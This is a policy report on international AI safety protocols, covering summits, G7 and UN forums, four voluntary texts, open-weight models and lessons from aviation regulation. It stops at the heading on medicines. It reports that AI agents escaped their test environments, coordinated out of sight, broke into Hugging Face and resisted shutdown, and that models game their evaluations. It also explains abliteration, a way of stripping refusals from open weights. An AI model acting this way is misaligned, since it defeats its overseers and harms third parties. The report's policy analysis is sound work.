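# Shared International Safety Protocols for AI and How National Approaches Can Align with Them

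## Advanced AI, its cross-border risks and the forums where governments meet

A shared AI safety protocol is a procedure that several countries accept for the most capable AI models. It sets out when and how a developer must test a model, what protective measures follow from the result, and who must be told about it. Governments have been looking for such procedures since 2023, through a series of summits and more recently through the United Nations. Over the same period, several of them have written their own rules, which differ in what they cover and how much they demand. A shared protocol therefore has to fit rules that already exist. How hard that is depends a good deal on what the models are and how they cross borders.

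### Frontier models and how they spread

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as translating a letter, writing software or helping to plan an experiment, whereas older AI programs mostly did one. In July 2026, UN News (2026) reported that over a billion people use conversational AI each week.

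The usual reference on how these models work and what can go wrong with them is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the first AI summit in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the panel that advised on the drafts. The published list includes China but not the United States, though many of the writers work at American universities. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it covers evidence only up to December 2025. That cutoff matters more in this field than in most. AI agents are systems that act on a computer by themselves, for instance by running code or browsing the web. Their capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven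 months, according to the first report of a scientific panel that advises the UN, as described in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, a year-old assessment is about two or three doublings behind.

Developers first pre-train a neural network on an enormous collection of text, images and other data. The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts to reduce the network's mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and a scoring system that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, filters, web access or other tools. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a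 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Few countries can afford that. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

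Use is far less concentrated. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it in an app, or sell access through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to it. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse, change the model or cut a user off. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models at the end of 2025 were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

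### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A government worried about a foreign AI model can set conditions for selling it domestically. This often works for a commercial service, because the company wants to keep its customers there. It does little about open-weight copies on people's own machines, and nothing to stop an attacker in a third country from using the model to attack a hospital network in the government's own country. The abilities of closed models can also spread. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of its ability without anyone publishing the weights. Model weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

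In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in September, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts it. Also in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models, so a rule that applies only from sale or public release would have come too late in any country.

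Few companies train frontier models, and many of them are in the United States and China, so those two governments could reach most of the risk by regulating developers at home. Other countries depend on what those two decide. Governments also have a more practical reason to work together. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that compatible ways of finding and reducing risks make each national regulator's job easier, because companies build for a global market.

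### Four dangers

International texts classify the dangers of advanced AI differently, but four recur: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, other kinds of misuse, and loss of control. The evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence of risk is strongest for cyberattacks. Models can find flaws in software and write malicious code. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders gain more. By July 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and reached the company's internal datasets and credentials, according to Tanner and colleagues.

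Most of the worry about AI and biological or chemical weapons comes from risks that developers have been unable to rule out. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would do so, and it remains hard to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as a narrow measure that all of them could support (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

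Other misuse includes fraud, blackmail, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and attempts to manipulate opinion. These certainly happen, but there are few good figures on how often. To illustrate the possible scale, if one in ten thousand of a billion weekly users tried to misuse a model, that would be 100,000 people a week. In June 2026, G7 leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

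Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence from 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The Hugging Face episode makes that judgement look less secure. An escape from a test environment does not meet the definition so long as the developer can still shut the agents down. But agents that escape, coordinate out of sight and break into another company's systems have several of the abilities that loss of control would require. The UN's scientific panel wrote in its July report that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, noted its further finding that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

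### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

Most proposals for managing these dangers involve testing a model, comparing the result with a preset limit, and adding protections if the result exceeds it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks; red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to look for weaknesses; and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule requires extra safeguards or notification. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that reduces the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, vetting its users or protecting its weights from theft.

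In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents, usually called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, that set out if-then commitments. A company might commit, for example, to vet users and tighten its filters before release if its tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice build a biological weapon. Each company writes its own framework, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Filling that gap would be much of what a shared protocol has to do.

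Every step in the sequence has a weak point. Test scores do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test may also find no problems only because the testers had too little time or access. Users can sometimes get around safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or breaking it into small pieces, so developers layer several safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses.

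Open-weight models pose the biggest problem here because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Developers can make this retraining less effective by removing dangerous material from the data before they train the model. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this was ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. Whichever defence they use, developers have to test the model before releasing its weights because they cannot fix the copies afterwards.

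### Where governments meet

No single international body oversees advanced AI or its cross-border risks. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues argued in 2025 that this would be premature, and that overlapping forums suit a fast-moving technology better because when one stalls, another can carry on. Governments currently rely on such overlapping forums, nearly all of which lack legal power.

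The summits came first, starting at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continuing in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and Delhi in 2026. They have no founding treaty and no authority over those who attend, so anything signed there, including the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, is a political promise. Bletchley produced two lasting results, the *International AI Safety Report* and a network of national testing institutes. The summits' emphasis has since shifted, as their names suggest, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a foreword to the safety report, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

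The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, likewise works by political declaration and cannot legally bind its members. When its leaders met at Évian in France on 15–17 June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined them for a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers. The scheme's reporting framework had been updated the month before.

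The UN, whose membership is universal, created two bodies in August 2025 through General Assembly resolution 79/325. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and answer to no government or company. Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) appeared on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first full report in 2027. The panel cannot bind governments, and its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its chairs declined to recommend any policy, on the ground that this would politicise the evidence.

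The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants exchange views and evidence but don't draft a treaty. The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, and it has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure for AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, so a safety protocol brought to this forum would not address what governments most want from it.

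The UN Security Council can make legally binding decisions, which the UN Charter requires all member states to carry out. It has 15 members, five of them permanent and with a veto. The Council held an open debate on AI in September 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* recounts. On 23 September 2026 France, which held the presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's remit.

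Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke, as did Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into two months earlier. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do.

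The meeting was a briefing, a format for hearing speakers, and a binding decision looks remote. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office and spoke for the United States, told the Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Russia's delegate held that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus between governments, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news agency dispatch. The United States and Russia both have a veto. Guterres can only appeal to governments, and he did so again in November, as Euronews reports in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor.

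## What a shared safety protocol contains

Politicians and company executives use the phrase "safety commitments" for very different texts, from a page of hopes to a detailed procedure. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a developer would have to do on the day its new model turned out to be dangerous, and who would notice if it did something else. To settle both, a shared protocol needs six parts:

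1. A trigger, meaning the event or measurement that starts the procedure, such as a training run above a certain size or a plan to release a model.
2. A test that someone must then run, with a description close enough that two testers would do roughly the same thing.
3. A required safeguard, which the developer must put in place if the result passes a capability threshold.
4. A duty to report, with a named recipient and a deadline, covering test results and serious incidents.
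5. Someone with authority to act, who can delay a release or order a shutdown when the developer disagrees.
6. A way to check that developers and governments are doing what they agreed to do.

An invented example has all six parts. Several countries agree that a developer must run a fixed set of biological-weapons tests before its own staff start using any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. If the model scores above a stated level, the developer moves the weights to isolated machines and tells its national AI institute within three days. The institute informs its counterparts abroad and can forbid release, and inspectors from another signatory country may read the test logs. The developer would choose when to test if there were no trigger, and a bad result might lead only to discussion if the institute couldn't forbid release.

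A shared protocol can include a part but put it in the wrong place. For example, a trigger tied to public release would have been badly placed in the Hugging Face break-in.

The definition is arguably too strict, because an agreement only to report serious incidents would be worth having even without a common test. The six parts do not have to be in one document or under one international body. Governments could agree on the trigger and the test and leave the power to halt a release to each country's regulator.

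### Principles, standards, laws and treaties

A statement of principles gives aims but no procedure. A company can hold such principles sincerely and still have no agreed test score at which it must stop. The latest such statement is the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed them.

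Technical standards set out detailed procedures, but nobody has to follow them until a law, a contract or a protocol requires it. A standard might specify how to run a red-teaming exercise, or how a company should organise its risk management, as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 does. A sensible protocol would probably refer to standards for its tests, so that engineers could update them without new diplomatic negotiations.

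A national law can have all six parts, since a state has regulators, inspectors and courts, but other countries have not accepted it. The EU's AI Act falls between a national law and a shared international protocol. It covers 27 countries, but they share one legal order, and it largely does not apply to developers with no business in Europe.

A treaty is a legal agreement that may or may not contain a safety protocol. The International Health Regulations contain much of one for epidemics. For example, they require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law requires countries to manage the risks of AI but lets them decide how, so it does not contain a protocol for frontier models. By 11 February 2025 it had 13 signatories,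 including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The four texts closest to a shared protocol for frontier AI are all voluntary or political, and none has been ratified or is backed by a court. Governments sometimes make the lack of legal force explicit. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreed in November 2026, states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". A consumer-protection agency might in principle act against a company that misleads its customers by breaking a public promise, but that is a weak basis for a safety regime.

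### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Some, such as labelling AI-made content or directing research at climate and health problems, have little to do with a safety protocol. Together, the others contain loose versions of two or three of the six parts.

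Under the first action, developers test their systems before and during deployment, using both their own staff and outsiders, and reduce the risks they find. Other actions have developers protect model weights, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents with governments and other companies. The actions therefore include testing, a general duty to apply safeguards, and something like a duty to report. But they set no thresholds that tie particular test results to particular safeguards, set no deadline for reporting, and give nobody authority to act.

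For the sixth part, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, launched a reporting framework in February 2025. The framework is a questionnaire on how a company carries out the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

No company signs the code itself. According to Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, the G7 members, including the United States, and the EU endorsed it, and a wider Friends Group spans over 50 countries and regions. China is outside both groups. When the questionnaire launched, thirteen companies pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. By late 2025 the OECD had answers from 20 organisations. These answers are evidence of participation but rather weak evidence of compliance, because a company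 can describe its red-teaming in a form without showing it to anyone.

Callegari and Alaamer, who work at the World Economic Forum, regard the looseness as a strength because a country with no AI regulator can align with the principles first and legislate later, and companies that report gain a reputation for openness. This seems to explain why so many countries joined, but the looseness also lets a country belong to the Friends Group without changing anything its developers do.

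### The Seoul commitments

Companies, not governments, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Three of the 20 are Chinese (Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax), and no later text of this kind has had as many Chinese signatories. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are notably absent.

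Of the four texts, only the commitments attach a consequence to a test result. Each company promises to assess its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explains how it will stay below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot stay below them.

That gives signatories a trigger, a test and a safeguard, but each company chooses its own. Signatories promise to be open with the public, except about information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, and to share more with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They have no deadline for reporting incidents. Each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold and only has to explain what role, if any, outsiders play in that decision.

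Governments at Seoul knew that separate thresholds were a problem. In a ministerial statement alongside the companies' text, 27 countries and the EU accepted a role in identifying risk thresholds. CFG's *Policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit Paris* quotes this passage and notes how much still lacked coordination. The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no common thresholds. The governments, including China, only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits in its declaration, according to Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*.

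Compliance is easiest to judge on the only promise with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR listed twelve companies with such frameworks, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories missing from the list. Counting xAI is generous, because what it published in February 2025 was a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months and published it in August.

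It is much harder to know whether companies follow the frameworks they have published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the safety documentation only some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Both positions may be defensible, since the commitments set no deadline for publishing such documents. The dispute remained unresolved because nobody had the authority to decide it.

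### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The third text came from heads of government. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched the one-page appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and list of signatories. At the launch there were 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Press reports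 a day later gave 21 countries, possibly because the text was open to further signatures.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, so hardly any frontier AI companies are under a government that signed.

On paper, this text addresses more of the six parts than the Hiroshima code does. The leaders want independent evaluators to test models before deployment and to have the access they need. They also want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This is the only one of the four texts in which crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act.

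But the leaders ask for these things without committing to do them. In the testing clause, they ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but it is not clear who would make the testing mandatory if the companies write the protocols. The thresholds have no values. A bad test result triggers no safeguard, and an institution that can convene a meeting may be unable to halt a release. Signatory governments also have very little to comply with, so one that did nothing further would be hard to accuse of breaking its word.

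### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed the same document this time, though the official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn and Sakana AI) and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil society groups. According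 to the Canadian page, the list is still being updated.

The published versions also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch page both include "verification" among the matters on which the participants wanted immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The omission may be a drafting slip, but verification is the sixth part of a protocol, and two signatories have published texts that differ on whether it was a priority.

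The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Germany and the European Commission backed the September appeal but are on neither official list.

The signatories deliberately worded some commitments more firmly than others. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment is the firmest safeguard in the document and the most relevant to what happened at Hugging Face. The language on independent evaluation is weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which gives a reluctant company wide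 discretion.

The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. For serious incidents, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. National regulators hold the authority, and the signatories promise to follow their safety standards. This is a reasonable way to supply the fifth part if a country has such a regulator. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which provide a modest check because employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test.

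The declaration sets no capability level that would trigger action, and its common framework for evaluation is still to come. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) criticised the declaration as lacking teeth, and Stanciuc notes the absence of shared risk limits. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. The declaration is less than a month old, so it has no compliance record yet. The repository and the standard format will be the easiest promises to check, though neither has a date.

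| Part | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None defined | Set by each company | "Pre-deployment"; thresholds without values | None |
| Test | Internal and external, method open | Risk assessment, method open | Requested, by independent evaluators | Common framework promised |
| Safeguard | General duty | Set by each company; no release if risk stays too high | None | Shutdown mechanisms; national standards |
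| Report | Public reports and incident sharing | Public, with exceptions | Incident sharing requested | Standard format promised; incident mechanism to explore |
| Authority | None | The company | Possible new institution | National regulators |
| Check | Published answers, no audit | Up to the company | Possible new institution | Outside evaluators "where appropriate"; whistleblowers |

The companies' text gives the most detail on what happens to a model, while the governments' texts give the most on who else should be involved. Nobody has yet combined the two. Governments may be tempted to adopt what a company has already written as a shortcut.

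### When governments cite a company's framework

Suppose three governments issue guidance that recommends one developer's safety framework by name. That framework could be mistaken for a shared protocol because it has capability thresholds, tests for each threshold and matching safeguards, so it does better on the first three parts than anything governments have signed together.

A company's safety framework does not become a shared protocol when governments cite it, because the company can still rewrite it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense for OpenAI, since holding back alone may not make the world much safer. But if a government had cited the framework, its safety rule would depend on the conduct of OpenAI's rivals. Citing the framework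 also does not commit governments to act when the company crosses a threshold, or even to tell each other.

The framework could become the core of a protocol if the governments fixed a particular version, required their approval for any change that weakened it, and gave someone outside the company the final decision on whether a model had passed. Other developers could then reasonably object that a competitor had written their rules around its own models and methods. Governments might do better to use the elements that several frameworks share, which is roughly what the Paris signatories mean by building on existing frameworks.

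### Open-weight models

Open-weight models fit the definition poorly for a different reason. The developer can meet every part of a protocol before it publishes the weights, but afterwards it cannot shut down copies that other people run, and it usually will not hear about incidents involving them.

Those who would leave open-weight models out of a protocol point first to their benefits. Researchers, small companies and countries with no frontier developer can study and adapt them, and a protocol built around monitoring and shutdown would in practice forbid anyone to publish weights. Holding a developer responsible for what somebody else does to its model a year later also seems unfair. And a restriction achieves little if people can download something similar elsewhere, so a release should be judged by the danger it adds. Partly for that reason, the US National Telecommunications and Information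 Administration recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights, and China has signed neither of the 2026 texts, so a strict protocol might move users to models that no signatory had tested.

One argument for covering open-weight models is that a pathogen recipe is equally dangerous whichever kind of model supplies it. An exemption would also give a developer whose model failed the test an incentive to release the weights, since doing so would avoid the required safeguards. Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. In one technique, called abliteration, a user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies the model's refusals and removes it from the weights, after which the model mostly stops refusing. The argument that open models add little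 danger applies to a model that resembles what is already available, but not to the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

The Paris signatories avoided the problem by limiting developers' promise of shutdown mechanisms to operations "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. They also "acknowledge" the risk of people removing safeguards, including by abliteration, and the importance of dealing with it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts them, could all sign these terms.

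The arguments for covering open-weight models look stronger, as long as the protocol applies only to models near the frontier and focuses mainly on the period before publication. A developer's decision to publish the weights would trigger the requirements. Testers would first remove the safeguards and retrain the model on harmful material, then measure its dangerous capabilities, because attackers will be able to make the same changes. If those capabilities exceeded the threshold, the developer could remove dangerous knowledge and repeat the tests, or offer access without releasing the weights. After publication, the duty to report incidents would have to pass to the companies that host or run the model. A regulator could order large hosts to take the model down but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

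Open weights make the developer's test results easier to check, since any national AI institute can download the model and repeat the tests without asking permission. But these checks happen after the release, too late for a bad result to stop it. A government that doubts the tests therefore has reason to set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, and to accept sometimes blocking a harmless release.

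## Identical rules, common minimums, mutual recognition and interoperability

Governments that accept a shared protocol still have to write it into their own laws, which can range from loosely compatible to identical. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) treats "harmonisation" and "interoperability" as two names for simplifying the rules that companies face. That is reasonable for companies, which mostly want to prepare their evidence once. But governments have good reason to distinguish the two terms, because they give up something different in each case.

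### Five degrees of agreement

Suppose a developer wants to sell a new model in Canada and Japan, and both governments worry that it could help someone build a biological weapon.

If two governments share only a vocabulary, they use terms such as "serious incident" and "capability threshold" in the same sense. Their rules may still have nothing in common, but officials can tell how far apart they are. Each government gives up the freedom to define its own terms. This is a small concession, but it still takes some negotiation because a definition can determine which companies a law covers.

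Rules are interoperable when they differ but the same evidence or procedures can be used for all of them. A developer runs one series of tests and sends the same report to the Canadian and Japanese governments. Each government compares the results with its own threshold, so Japan may refuse a model that Canada admits. Both governments give up the right to demand evidence in a form that nobody else uses. Faveri and colleagues illustrate the idea with the shipping container. Lorries can drive on the left or the right, at 80 or 150 kilometres an hour, as long as no country requires containers that don't fit other countries' ships and railways.

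Under mutual recognition, Japan would accept Canada's test or approval in place of its own, even though the two countries' rules differ. This would save Japan the work of testing, but Japan would not examine the evidence itself and would have to rely on the competence and honesty of Canadian officials.

Under a common minimum, both governments require at least a fixed set of tests and safeguards, and either may ask for more. They give up the freedom to require less, for instance to attract developers.

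Harmonisation makes the rules identical across countries, including the tests and thresholds. Each government gives up the freedom to be stricter or laxer, and if it finds a mistake in a shared rule, it has to persuade the others before correcting it.

Identical rules, common minimums, mutual recognition and interoperability do not form a single scale, because a government can give up some control over what its rules say, over who judges whether a company has met them, or over both. Two countries may have identical rules and still each insist on doing their own inspections, or they may trust each other's inspectors even though their rules differ. Aviation, medicines and banking have combined the two kinds of control in different ways, but in all three, governments found it easier to agree on what the rules should say than to rely on somebody else's judgement.

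### Civil aviation

International flying is based on the Chicago Convention, which governments signed in December 1944. It came into force in April 1947, after 26 of them had ratified it, and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. The governments agreed to the treaty because they expected civil flying to grow after the war, not in response to a particular crash. Its preamble also warns that the abuse of aviation could threaten general security (ICAO, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1944).

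Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits members to work towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards for them. Article 33 adds mutual recognition by requiring each country to accept another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

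Article 38 requires a government that cannot follow a standard, or sees a need to depart from it, to notify ICAO immediately of the difference between its own practice and the standard. When ICAO amends a standard, a government that does not make the same change has sixty days to report this, and ICAO's governing council then informs all the other members. ICAO also asks governments to classify each difference, for example as stricter than the standard. A difference can also limit where an aircraft may fly. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must list the shortfalls, and it may not fly into another country without that country's permission.

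A government can depart from the shared rules, but it must disclose that it has done so. This requirement seems well worth copying for AI. If a country's law did not let its national AI institute test models before release, the country would have to declare that, and other countries could then decline to rely on its approvals.

In practice, governments report their differences badly. In 2013, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* described the state of notification as "far from satisfactory". Most of the governments that failed to report differences had no effective procedure for identifying them, which suggests weak administration more than concealment. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that governments had reported, in some cases taking an average of 22 months after an amendment took effect.

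Flying has nevertheless become very safe. ICAO counted four fatal accidents on 38 million flights in 2025. How much the treaty contributed is hard to tell, because manufacturers and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, and national oversight averages only 69% in ICAO's audits.

The EU and the United States went further than the treaty requires. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gradually did less of its own checking of aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that could act on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA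 asked a panel of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review how it had approved the flight controls. The panel found that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). To the extent that EASA had relied on the FAA's approval, it had therefore relied on an inadequate assessment.

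EASA then took some of the work back. Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021) reports that EASA insisted on reviewing all the aircraft's critical systems itself, which irked Boeing and some US officials. It cleared the aircraft only in January 2021. Air Freight News reports that EASA's director told the European Parliament the agency had "stopped this trend" towards less independent review. Canadian and Brazilian designs would also get closer scrutiny, although the FAA had led the MAX's certification. Relations between EASA and the FAA have since improved, and the journalist David Shepardson reports that they are working on a data-sharing agreement.

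Trade disputes can also damage trust in approvals. In January 2026, President Donald Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify four Gulfstream business jets. Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026) reports that he threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft and said the United States would decertify new ones. Less than four weeks later, Canada certified the remaining two models, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Its engineers may have been ready to approve them anyway, since the FAA and EASA had already certified one of the two. But anyone who relies on a Canadian certificate now has some reason to wonder whether the threats influenced the decision.

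### Medicines

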